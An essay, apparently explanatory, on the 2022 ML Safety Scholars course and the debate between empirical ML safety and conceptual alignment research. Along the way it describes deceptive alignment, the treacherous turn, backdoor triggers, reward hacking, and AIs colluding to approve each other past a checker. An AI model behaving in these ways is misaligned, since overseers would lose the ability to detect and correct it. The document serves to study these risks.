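# ML Safety Scholars and the "ML safety" approach compared with conceptual alignment research

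## The 2022 course and the two approaches to AI safety behind it

Machine Learning Safety Scholars (MLSS) was a paid, fully remote summer course for about a hundred students, most of them undergraduates. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran it once, in 2022. The students first learned machine learning, the methods by which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. They then studied what the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, calls "ML safety", research that uses the methods and standards of machine learning to study the dangers of AI. Some of those dangers are existential risks, meaning they could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

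ML safety developed alongside an older approach, conceptual alignment research, in which researchers study advanced AI through argument, definitions and mathematics more than through experiments on existing models. People in both groups worried about the same catastrophes but disagreed about what kind of work on them was useful.

### Two ways of working

In 2022 the best-known center of conceptual work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center also did conceptual work. Researchers posted much of this work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, where other researchers judged it in the comments. Progress could be a better definition, a theorem, or a clear account of a way AI might fail.

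Deceptive alignment is an example of the last kind. A deceptively aligned AI has the wrong goals and behaves well during training to keep them. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors set out three conditions for this, and *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by a participant in the conceptual research program Refine, repeats them. The AI must have a goal that extends across training updates, understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Hubinger and his co-authors worked these out by asking what deception would require, without having a model that showed it.

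ML safety researchers mostly worked in university departments and company laboratories, and they wrote for big machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. There, progress usually meant a better score on a benchmark, a shared test that lets different groups compare their methods. For example, a new anomaly detector counts as an advance if it catches more unfamiliar inputs with fewer false alarms. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who managed MLSS, argued for this approach in Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts from 2022. The two approaches overlapped. Christiano, for example, had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, an experimental method that trains a model towards outputs people rate highly, before he turned to theory.

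### Four areas, and two meanings of "alignment"

The Center's course divides the field into four areas, following *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. They define ML safety as machine learning research intended to make society's use of the technology do more good, with particular attention to long-term risks and rare, extreme events. They chose problems that researchers could start on, or continue, within the next few years.

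The first area is robustness, a model's ability to withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks. A driverless car has to stop at stop signs, but it also has to ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The second area, monitoring, means finding out what a model is doing or might do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a facial recognition system that guards a building and works normally until someone arrives wearing a particular piece of jewelry. The system then opens the door, because an attacker trained it to respond to the jewelry. Researchers who work on monitoring try to find such hidden triggers before anyone uses them.

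In this scheme, alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue hard-to-specify human values. In a boat-racing game where the score stood in for racing well, one AI agent got a high score without finishing the race: it went the wrong way, caught fire and ran into other boats. Systemic safety concerns the surroundings in which people use AI. One example is using machine learning to patch insecure code, since intruders could seize control of an AI system through the ordinary software it runs on. In 2021 the four authors wrote about AI-assisted hacking mostly as a future threat. In October 2026 an issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* led with AI-driven cybersecurity problems and fears of a "Hackpocalypse".

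This is a broad definition of safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, focuses on alignment and robustness. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that the 2021 list also covers monitoring and systemic effects.

The alignment community, by contrast, often uses "alignment" for the whole problem of getting advanced AI to pursue what people intend. This usage extends well beyond conceptual researchers. Google DeepMind's alignment team describes *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM alignment team* as an introduction to AI alignment, and the course covers governance as well as technical work. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the Center acknowledges that definitions vary and adopts a narrow one, in which alignment reduces hazards from models "pursuing the wrong goals". The Center's own terms have also varied,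 and a syllabus in the repository for its *Introduction to ML Safety* has the heading "Control" where the 2021 paper has "Alignment".

The two meanings of "alignment" lead to misunderstandings, as the Refine participant's review shows. The reviewer, an engineer from the oil and gas industry, could not see how better cyberdefense helps with "the ultimate goal of making AIs aligned to human values". That doubt is fair if alignment is the ultimate goal, but cyberdefense doesn't need to serve alignment if alignment is one of four ways to lower the risk. The reviewer also asked why a model whose goals hold up in new settings would not count as aligned. It might in the wide sense of the word, if its goals were right to begin with, but ML safety classifies some of the work on making goals hold up as robustness.

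In one exchange in the review, the disagreement is about substance as well as wording. The reviewer valued the course because it could give others more time to address "the hard problem". Woodside replied that the course's creators reject this framing and see many hard problems, each of which needs repeated work. Whether someone sees most of the Center's syllabus as central safety work or as a way of postponing it depends on whether they believe there is a single central difficulty.

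The vocabulary also means that little of the course's material on deceptive alignment appears under "alignment". The Center placed research on trojans (hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model) under "monitoring". It included them mainly because methods for detecting them might also detect a treacherous turn, when an AI that has so far cooperated begins to act against its overseers.

### The course as designed

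MLSS aimed to teach undergraduates machine learning skills they could later use in empirical AI safety research. The regranting program of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, paid for the course. Students received $4,500 for completing everything, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. Applicants needed to know calculus, some linear algebra or statistics, and how to program, ideally in Python, but they did not need to know any machine learning. The plan called for 30 to 40 hours of work a week for nine weeks, from June 20 to August 19, with each week covering about three weeks' worth of university lectures.

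| Week | Subject | Source of the material |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Machine learning: perceptrons, features, regression | MIT |
| 3–5 | Deep learning: neural networks, image and language models, an overview of reinforcement learning | University of Michigan, New York University, Hugging Face |
| 6 | Risk management, robustness | Hendrycks |
| 7 | Monitoring, alignment | Hendrycks |
| 8 | Systemic safety, further discussion of existential risk | Hendrycks |
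| 9 | Optional final project | |

The first five of the eight teaching weeks covered material that any good computer science department might teach, and the remaining weeks covered safety. This order makes sense if safety research consists largely of experiments on existing systems, because researchers need to know how those systems work to run the experiments. In his retrospective on the program, Woodside says that conceptual research also requires knowledge of deep learning. The Center recommended AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course by Richard Ngo, as the best conceptual overview available. It set out to add the missing lectures and assignments on empirical research, for people who might not already take existential risk seriously.

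MLSS kept conceptual material mainly as readings, which students discussed every week from the start. Woodside gives the example of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks the argument for catastrophe into premises and assigns a probability to each. Woodside explains that "conceptual" here meant broad readings like this one, not particular conceptual research agendas. He thought the readings were important because the online lectures, which focused on machine learning, did not give the same foundation.

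In the eighth week, a lecture on possible existential hazards included deceptive alignment, the treacherous turn, weaponization and dangerously persuasive AI. Another covered capabilities externalities, the gains in general AI ability that safety work can produce as a side effect. Students also heard talks from Carlsmith, Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, the machine learning researchers Victoria Krakovna, David Krueger and Sam Bowman, and Alex Lawsen. Hendrycks held a session too. Most of these events drew 15 to 20 students.

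The Center left out of its safety lectures any research area that did not yet have an empirical machine learning component. Carlsmith's report treats power-seeking as central to the danger, yet when the Center announced the lectures, the one on making AI systems averse to power was still to come because so little experimental work existed. Students could read the argument for worrying about the problem but had no lecture on how to work on it. In the assignments, they programmed anomaly detectors, trojan detectors and defenses against adversarial attacks. The course therefore used conceptual arguments mostly to motivate work done with machine learning methods.

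### Who finished, and what they reported

More than 450 people applied. The program admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. These figures, and nearly all other public information about how the summer went, come from Woodside, who notes that his views do not necessarily represent the Center's.

Thirteen of the students who left cited personal, family or health reasons, and twelve wanted to spend their time on something else. Eight found the course harder or more time-consuming than they had expected, and eight had plagiarized (some students fell into more than one group). Many had ticked a box confirming that they had 30 to 40 hours a week available but wrongly assumed that the figure was exaggerated. Among graduates, 78 percent reported spending more than 20 hours a week on the course, and 47 percent more than 30.

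Deep learning took longer than planned, and the program stretched to ten weeks. Woodside estimates that students spent about two weeks on ML safety instead of the planned three, which is a small share for a safety course. He recommends dropping the introductory machine learning material, giving deep learning more time, and protecting the time set aside for safety.

In an anonymous survey at the end, 44 of the 63 graduates said the program had made them see AI safety as a more important problem, and one said it had made them see it as less important. All the graduates responded because they had to complete the survey to receive their final stipend, but the survey excluded students who had dropped out. About 42 percent of all the students who started are therefore known to have become more concerned. The students had also read a fairly one-sided case. Woodside writes that he would now include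 more counterarguments, such as those of the AI researcher Katja Grace.

A bigger limit on the survey is that MLSS mostly trained people already sympathetic to AI safety, rather than recruiting from mainstream machine learning. Ninety percent of graduates had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI risk among its main causes. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29 percent had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or something like it. This is unsurprising, since the program advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, through the movement's virtual programs, and in its local groups. Hendrycks had written the safety lectures with skeptical machine learning researchers in mind, but most students in the lectures' first large trial already thought the subject mattered.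 Their answers are decent evidence that the teaching was useful to people like them, but poor evidence about how a typical machine learning student would respond.

Woodside planned a survey for the following spring of what graduates went on to do, and called it "the real test". The Center does not appear to have published any results, so the long-run effect of the course is unknown.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (July 2023) provides the nearest substitute, a set of estimates from models built for the Center. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Work on topics that the Center considers more relevant counts for more. MLSS would yield an estimated 6.4 extra quality-adjusted research years for $330,000, or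 19 per million dollars. The estimates are 340 per million dollars for undergraduate research stipends and 140 for a student group at a top university.

The modelers attribute MLSS's low figure mainly to how little it changed the relevance of participants' later research. That is consistent with the students already being on their way into AI safety. But the modelers assumed this small change rather than deriving it from graduates' careers. They describe most of their inputs as first-pass guesses and warn that the result could differ by a factor of a thousand between two plausible views about which research is relevant. The ranking gives some reason to doubt that a long, expensive beginners' course was the best use of the money, but the figure of 19 is weak evidence on its own.

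### What replaced it

MLSS did not run again in 2023. By July of that year, the Center for AI Safety had discontinued it in favor of Introduction to ML Safety, an "abridged version" that it had first offered in the fall of 2022 and expected to be more cost-effective. The new course lasted eight weeks at about five hours a week, paid $1,000 to students who could legally work in the United States, and required a background in deep learning. In effect, the Center kept the last third of MLSS and left applicants to learn the rest elsewhere. The course had one track for people new to AI safety and another for people who knew the conceptual arguments and wanted to start on empirical work.

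A second round, *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, ran from February to April, and a third followed that summer with the stipend reduced to $500. The Center for AI Safety said the summer round focused on empirical research "rather than conceptual work" and expected little overlap with AGI Safety Fundamentals.

The next change was Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a textbook for readers with no technical background. The Center's launch post, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), describes AI safety as "more than just a machine learning problem" and draws on economics, game theory and international relations. The textbook still covers the four areas, but the contents list on the Center's *Featured Projects* page places them within one of its eight chapters, "Single Agent Safety". Other chapters cover collective action problems and governance.

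A free online course accompanied the book, with nine weeks of small-group discussion and a four-week project. *AISN #45* (2024), the Center's review of that year, reports that the first run had 240 participants. That is more than twice the intake of MLSS. *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (2025), by Anders Edson of the Center, invited political scientists to join a cohort running from November 2025 to February 2026. In November 2026 the book's website offered the text for free, an audiobook, and a shorter free course on Coursera. The Coursera course has three modules, which cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and strategies for governing AI.

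## The case for doing safety research inside mainstream machine learning

The Center's courses rested on an argument about method that Hendrycks and Woodside made in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a planned series of six posts, of which they published five. In their view, safety research based on mathematics and theory had made little progress and was still looking for concrete directions. Teams working on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, got results faster but often made AI more capable along the way. Hendrycks and Woodside proposed adopting the research habits of machine learning, avoiding gains in general capabilities, and working on the institutions around the technology as well as the technology itself. They offered this as a complement to existing approaches, not a replacement.

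### Small problems that researchers can measure

According to Hendrycks and Woodside, machine learning researchers approach a distant goal by finding a smaller, measurable problem that resembles it. They compare this to testing a racing bicycle in a wind tunnel, which is simpler than a road but similar enough to teach the designer something. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Few researchers care about sorting pictures of cats, but attempts to classify images better produced many components of modern neural networks, because what works on images often works on other data. A good metric lets researchers detect even minor improvements and build on them.

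Hendrycks and Woodside also want researchers to have to convince anonymous reviewers, although they admit that peer review works badly. In 2014 the organizers of the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same sample of papers, and the second committee rejected 57 percent of the papers that the first accepted. If the decisions had been random, it would have rejected 77.5 percent of them. Hendrycks and Woodside still think young researchers need blunt comments from strangers, and they prefer review to "trial by upvote", a phrase that fits the forums where much conceptual work appeared.

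Hendrycks and Woodside's distrust of theory has a historical basis. In the 1980s researchers treated computer vision as a branch of applied mathematics, and many able people worked on it for years without solving it. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data later did far better. The two see deep learning as closer to engineering than to natural science, because people try many things, keep what works, and explain it later, if at all. They did not expect theory to make these systems safe, since it had done so little to make them capable. They also thought that conceptual research could not absorb many newcomers while its practitioners were unsure what to work on; a benchmark gives newcomers a definite task.

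An early commenter objected that this reduces safety to finding good metrics for safe behavior. The commenter added that researchers had predicted some failures of machine learning systems from theory before anyone observed them, and that plenty of people were already doing iterative engineering. Woodside thought iterative engineering could make AI safe, but he agreed that if it never could, its success at making AI capable would be irrelevant, and people should work on theory however poor the odds. How much machine learning's track record matters therefore depends on whether repeated testing can improve safety.

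### Whether the measurable problems are the hard ones

Soares doubted that testing of this kind would reach the main difficulty. In *On How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (July 2022), he considered whether each of about a dozen research proposals dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn, a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities start to generalize to many new domains but whatever made it behave well doesn't keep up. His analogy is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented birth control. Soares thought most newcomers to alignment were studying features of current systems that had little to do with this problem. He compared them to a pandemic preparedness field that puts most of its effort into getting people to eat healthier food.

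Soares does not name Hendrycks, and neither does Yudkowsky, who in June 2022 published a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. But Soares comes close when he criticizes people who train language models to answer "morality" questions and convince themselves that alignment is easy. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend machine ethics, which includes training models to represent human values. But they don't conclude that alignment is easy, and they warn that a model of ethics might fail under pressure from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

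Soares's exchange with Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, shows the disagreement over a single experiment. Armstrong and his colleagues had made a benchmark from pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labeled pictures, the expression and the word always agree, so a classifier could learn to use either. It is then shown a smiling face with "SAD" written across it. A good classifier should detect that two features could explain its labels, and ask a person about the ambiguous picture. Armstrong hoped to develop this into a way of updating an AI's goals correctly as its understanding of the world changes. He had turned to experiments after years of work in the area because he had decided that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least for the time being.

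Soares thought the idea was worth implementing but shallow. In his view, asking for clarification helps specify a goal, but this is useful only to someone who already knows how to make a very capable AI pursue a goal they choose. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, said that making an image classifier more cautious and making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe are different problems, like building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

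Soares still supports experiments, but he objects to the choice of problems. He wants more work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, which is as empirical as anything in the Center's syllabus. His position is hard to test, however, because he does not expect researchers to get much more evidence before the sharp left turn than they already had in 2022. If he is right, good results on today's models should not reassure anyone, but there is also no experiment to wait for that might persuade people who doubt the sharp left turn.

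Hendrycks and Woodside have a partial answer, since they did not expect most current methods to last either. They doubt that anyone working on safety in the late 2000s could have invented an algorithm still useful in 2022, because new machine learning techniques regularly replace old ones. Datasets, research communities and professional norms survive these changes. They argue that if more people had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been more professors in 2022 to train students in it. By this argument, a safety benchmark can be worth having even if every method that does well on it becomes obsolete.

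### Accidents without a root cause

The emphasis on norms and institutions comes from the study of industrial accidents. Older methods of hazard analysis looked for a root cause that set off a chain of events. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that this leaves out feedback loops and indirect causes, and that investigators learn more by asking how various factors contributed. They break risk down with a rough equation:

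Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A chemical company can lower the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals, building its plant far from towns, or giving workers protective clothing. A longer version of the equation divides by people's ability to cope with an accident, which may be zero if they lose control of a powerful AI.

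Many of the contributing factors are social. Hendrycks and Mazeika particularly emphasize safety culture, the attitudes towards safety of the people who build a system. Nancy Leveson, an expert on the safety of complex systems, calls it the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. The cost of safety features also matters, because designers are more likely to include cheap ones. Other factors are competition and alarm fatigue, in which operators see so many warnings that they begin to ignore them.

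A researcher who takes this view can justify work that doesn't fix a particular failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika's running example is anomaly detection. A detector can trigger a fail-safe when a model encounters something unusual, and a better detector can reduce alarm fatigue. If the method is simple and reliable by the time a crisis makes politicians want to act, they can write it into regulation. Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite a report for the US Department of Defense estimating that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. This is a reason to have such tools ready before anyone builds the most dangerous systems.

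People can claim indirect benefits for almost any research. Hendrycks and Woodside recognize this problem and warn that work loosely connected to existential risk can drift away from it, especially when the people doing the work have other motives. They want researchers and funders who care about the risk to keep checking for this drift. That safeguard relies on the judgment of a few people, in an approach that otherwise emphasizes measurement.

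They also conclude from the systems view that the field should diversify its research, as investors diversify their holdings. One commenter thought the analogy mistaken because investors accept a lower expected return in exchange for less variance, whereas people trying to prevent extinction should care only about how much they reduce its probability. By that reasoning, variety helps if the leading line of research has reached diminishing returns, or if trying several lines teaches the field which is best. The commenter was unsure whether such a small field had reached diminishing returns, but agreed that the value of information probably favored some variety.

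Soares supports efforts to get AI companies to cooperate on safety, since an agreement would relieve the time pressure. He does not expect these efforts to succeed, and he thinks the technical problem would remain if they did. Hendrycks still takes the systems view. His 2024 textbook concludes its discussion of complex systems by describing AI safety as a "wicked problem" that calls for continuing effort, rather than a mathematical puzzle with a final solution.

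### Reasoning about an AI without limits

Hendrycks and Woodside use the term "asymptotic reasoning" for a habit among alignment researchers. A researcher imagines an AI of unlimited ability, asks whether a safety method would work on it, and discards the method if it would not. They consider this exercise useful but think it would be a mistake to base every research agenda on it.

Critics of asymptotic reasoning complain that it draws people towards mathematical guarantees, which are very hard to get for deep learning. Information security specialists try to make attacks more expensive rather than look for airtight guarantees. Asymptotic reasoning also deprives researchers of feedback, because nobody knows what kind of system will become superintelligent. It typically assumes one superintelligence working against humanity, although there could be several that restrain each other. An AI that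 surpasses people only at creating biological weapons could also cause a catastrophe sooner. Research of this kind does very little for the safety culture of the people who will build powerful AI.

Part of the dispute is about Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. For instance, someone who tries to increase human happiness by maximizing the number of people smiling may get smiles without happiness. Some people infer that a powerful AI will exploit any flaw in any objective. Hendrycks and Woodside conclude only that objectives need other systems to keep them in check. Large companies pursue profit, but they generally don't hire hitmen to kill their competitors' leaders, because governments intervene. Companies do find loopholes in the precise rules of tax law, but a judge who applies a standard such as "reasonable" is harder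 to get around. Hendrycks and Woodside want AI systems to provide similar checks, for example as lie detectors or as filters that block attempts to gain power. They point out that a scenario with unlimited attackers should also include unlimited defenders.

They accept that this has limits, because judges cannot restrain someone far more intelligent than themselves, and the AI systems meant to check each other might collude.

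Yudkowsky expects AIs to collude. In one of his examples, one AI designs microscopic machines and a second checks the design for danger. The two have different goals, neither of them good for people, so the designer offers the checker half the universe in exchange for approval. People cannot join the bargain because they cannot verify what an AI has committed to. The example assumes that very advanced AIs could inspect each other well enough to trust such an offer. Hendrycks and Woodside hope that research on making AI honest will reduce the chance of collusion.

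Yudkowsky's main argument is that researchers will not get to retry. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone who could have learned from it. Researchers would have to develop their safety methods on weaker systems, and those methods would have to work the first time they were used on a dangerous one. He expects some problems to appear only then. A weak model never has a real opportunity to overpower its operators, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. Researchers can try to create such problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky grants that this helps to the extent that they foresee the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that carry over to stronger systems, but he doubts that they will manage all three.

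Yudkowsky's position differs somewhat from the one Hendrycks and Woodside attack. He says explicitly that he is not asking for proof. He would settle for an AGI that performs some world-changing engineering task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks researchers could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. Hendrycks and Woodside respond to the argument that there is only one chance by saying that extinction either happens or doesn't, but its probability can take any value, and careful work can lower it. Yudkowsky could agree and still deny that the work they recommend lowers the probability by much.

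### Nines of reliability

Hendrycks and Mazeika use a measure from reliability engineering to argue that gradual improvement is worth a great deal. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, it has *k* nines of reliability, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

For a success rate of 90 percent, 1 − *p* is 0.1 and *k* is 1. For 99.9 percent, 1 − *p* is 0.001 and *k* is 3, and for 99.99 percent, 1 − *p* is 0.0001 and *k* is 4. Each additional nine divides the chance of failure by ten.

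Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this to the survival of civilization by assuming that an existential catastrophe follows a Poisson process, though they call the assumption simplistic. Under it, the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, and the expected time until a catastrophe is one divided by that chance.

| Chance of getting through a year | Nines | Expected years until catastrophe | Chance of getting through a century |
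|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | 99.0% |

Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, an increase of only 0.09 percentage points, multiplies the expected survival time by ten. Under this assumption, adding another nine is always worthwhile.

The result changes if nearly all the danger lies in one event, such as the first use of an AI able to take over. Improving from three nines to four then raises the chance of survival from 99.9 to 99.99 percent and adds less than a tenth of a percent to the expected survival time. Most of the benefit comes from reaching the first nine. Yudkowsky is concerned with this low end of the scale, and Hendrycks with the high end. Yudkowsky would settle for a little over a 50 percent chance of success, or 0.3 nines. He thinks practically all the difficulty lies in making survival possible at all, and that reducing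 the risk to 5 percent, or 1.3 nines, would then probably take only slightly more effort.

Independence also matters when engineers combine several defenses, as Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently. If a shared weakness makes all three miss the same attacks, they are no better than one. Yudkowsky expects something like this because he thinks a rapid gain in AI ability would break many safeguards at about the same time.

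### A position between the two

Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's co-authors on the 2021 paper that set out the four areas, took both sides seriously in *More Is Different for AI* (2022), where he calls them Engineering and Philosophy. Both sides expect the problem of AI systems with the wrong objectives to get worse. The Engineering side bases this on cases like Facebook's recommender system, and the Philosophy side on conceptual arguments like those in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The Philosophy side is more confident and thinks the problem could threaten humanity's existence. The two sides agree that models need to cope with situations unlike their training, but they mostly make very different predictions about the main risks and how to address them.

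Steinhardt's title refers to the idea that systems can change in kind as they grow, which is a reason not to rely only on what current models do. But he also thinks that experimental findings often hold surprisingly well for later systems. In *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control* (2023), he applied the first idea to safety engineering. He considers reliability and redundancy useful ideas, but argues that neural networks, as complex adaptive systems, create control problems that standard engineering methods do not address. Hendrycks and Woodside also describe neural networks as complex systems, and take this as a reason for more experiments.

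### Experiments become the norm

Mainstream machine learning researchers did take an interest. NeurIPS hosted an ML Safety Workshop with prizes in 2022. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the *Opening Remarks* at another workshop, meant to introduce mainstream researchers to alignment. He described two fields that worked on related questions but had almost no contact until quite recently. He said early thinkers about alignment had not let the limits of existing technology restrain them.

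Interest in the research topics is weaker evidence that people accepted the reasons behind them. In the fifth Pragmatic AI Safety post, Hendrycks and Woodside explain that much of the academic audience for the 2021 paper would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. A researcher could start working on anomaly detection after reading that paper without having seen the argument about catastrophe, let alone agreed with it.

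By 2025, most technical work in AI safety had become empirical and involved existing models, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), though this is a general observation and not a count of papers. One of the paper's central examples is fine-tuning models on human preferences, which Hendrycks and Woodside thought likely to increase general capabilities. So the field adopted experimental methods without adopting all of Hendrycks and Woodside's program.

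Harding and Kirk-Giannini are mainly interested in what should count as AI safety. They argue that the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They reject definitions limited to catastrophes, and cite the 2021 paper's emphasis on long-term risks as an example of the tendency to define the field that way. They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because it would exclude central conceptual questions, such as whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm people, and because traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of harm from AI that acts on its own.

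Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree with Hendrycks and Woodside that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist. But the claim that such work reduces catastrophic risk from future systems also assumes that those systems will be similar enough to present ones for the lessons to carry over. Methods for interpreting transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models, might not work on whatever replaces them. Experiments on present systems do not establish this assumption, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think its plausibility varies from case to case.

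## How to tell a safety gain from a capabilities gain

Experiments on present models can mislead researchers even if future systems resemble them. A method may raise a safety score only because it makes the model more capable in general, and a more capable model can be more dangerous in other ways. To detect this, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that a researcher first work out which part of the risk a project might reduce, then measure how the method affects the model's general capabilities.

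### Choosing a problem

Hendrycks and Mazeika match the four areas of ML safety to the factors in their risk equation: hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

| Area | What it reduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | Training a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it |
| Monitoring | Exposure | Finding a hidden trigger before anyone uses it |
| Alignment | Hazards inherent in the model | Making a model less inclined to seek power |
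| Systemic safety | All three factors, in the surroundings | Using machine learning to detect malicious software |

To help researchers choose among problems, Hendrycks and Woodside rate twelve of them from one to three for importance, neglectedness (how little work others are doing) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). Honest AI gets three, three and two. Transparency, their name for interpretability, gets three for importance but one for both neglectedness and tractability. Soares wanted more interpretability work, but in the fifth Pragmatic AI Safety post, Hendrycks and Woodside objected that the field already had plenty of funding and had not met its own goals, such as finding a function that another person had hidden in a model. The ratings are rough, and they estimate the value of one more researcher, not of a whole field.

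### Why a higher safety score may not mean less risk

Greater intelligence can help or harm safety. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause an accident through ignorance, but it can also do more damage, on its own or in the hands of a malicious user. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to the distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since a knowledgeable and rigorous agent is not necessarily honest or kind.

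Researchers can confuse safety gains with capabilities gains when a method produces both, as pretraining can. Training a model first on a large general dataset makes it more accurate at later tasks, and can also improve its robustness and its ability to detect anomalies. Someone who reported only the gains in robustness and anomaly detection would appear to have done safety research.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the problem with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to raise its safety score. Model B has a higher safety score than A and the same general capabilities, while model C scores higher on both. The table adds a fourth model, D, to their example and uses invented numbers, on the assumption that the safety score ordinarily rises by one point for each point of capability.

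| Model | General capabilities | Safety score | Safety score expected at that capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 55 | 70 | 55 |

Model B scores ten points higher on safety than an equally capable ordinary model. Model C has the same safety score as B, but any ordinary model as capable as C would also have that score. C's ten extra points of capability are a capabilities externality, and their effect on overall risk is unclear.

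Model D is 15 points above expectation, so it improves the safety-capabilities balance, but it still adds five points of capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve the balance, and suggest that more cautious researchers also avoid capabilities externalities. Model D meets the first standard but fails the second. Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of a safety-capabilities "ratio", but the two scores have no common unit, so dividing one by the other would mean little. Comparing a model with the usual trend avoids this problem.

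In practice, they recommend measuring both the change in the safety metric, such as accuracy under attack, and the change in something that usually goes along with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. The second measurement is useful only to the extent that it reflects general capabilities. A method could leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still give other researchers an idea for building a stronger model.

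### Anomaly detection as a worked example

Researchers often measure anomaly detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each input a score for how unusual it looks, and an operator chooses the score at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also produces more false alarms. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple interpretation:

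AUROC = P(a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input)

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect detector gets 100 percent.

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted how well image classifiers detected anomalous images against their accuracy on ImageNet. More accurate classifiers tended to be better detectors, so a researcher could report progress on anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier. But the trend line reaches an AUROC of only about 88 percent at perfect accuracy, which means the detector would rank a normal image as more unusual than an anomalous one in about 12 percent of pairs. Any further gains would have to come from methods that improve detection without relying on higher accuracy.

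The 88 percent figure is an extrapolation, and the real relationship might change before accuracy reaches 100 percent. Still, researchers can improve detection without improving classification. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, most researchers in the area take a fixed model and look for better ways to extract anomaly scores from it, which largely avoids externalities. Another method, outlier exposure, trains a detector on varied examples of unusual data and makes it better at spotting kinds of anomaly it has not seen. Some common techniques for improving models make detection worse, including mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples.

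### Separating safety from ability within a goal

Some goals, such as truthfulness, combine safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs about the world. A calibrated model expresses the right amount of confidence. When it claims to be 70 percent sure, it is right about 70 percent of the time. An honest model reports what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

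The division doesn't remove every externality. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that a lie detector for AI could uncover knowledge a model wasn't using, which might help someone bring out more advanced abilities. They suggest studying how a model represents truth rather than extracting its knowledge.

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply similar reasoning to human preferences. Companies have long collected people's judgments of translations and search results to improve their products. Training a language model on judgments of its summaries or code also rewards general ability, because users prefer smarter models, though developers may describe the training as teaching human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose modeling lasting values instead, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure. This also risks improving general capabilities, because an AI that judges actions by their consequences must predict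 those consequences. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore recommend relying on models' existing predictive abilities.

### The X-Risk Sheet

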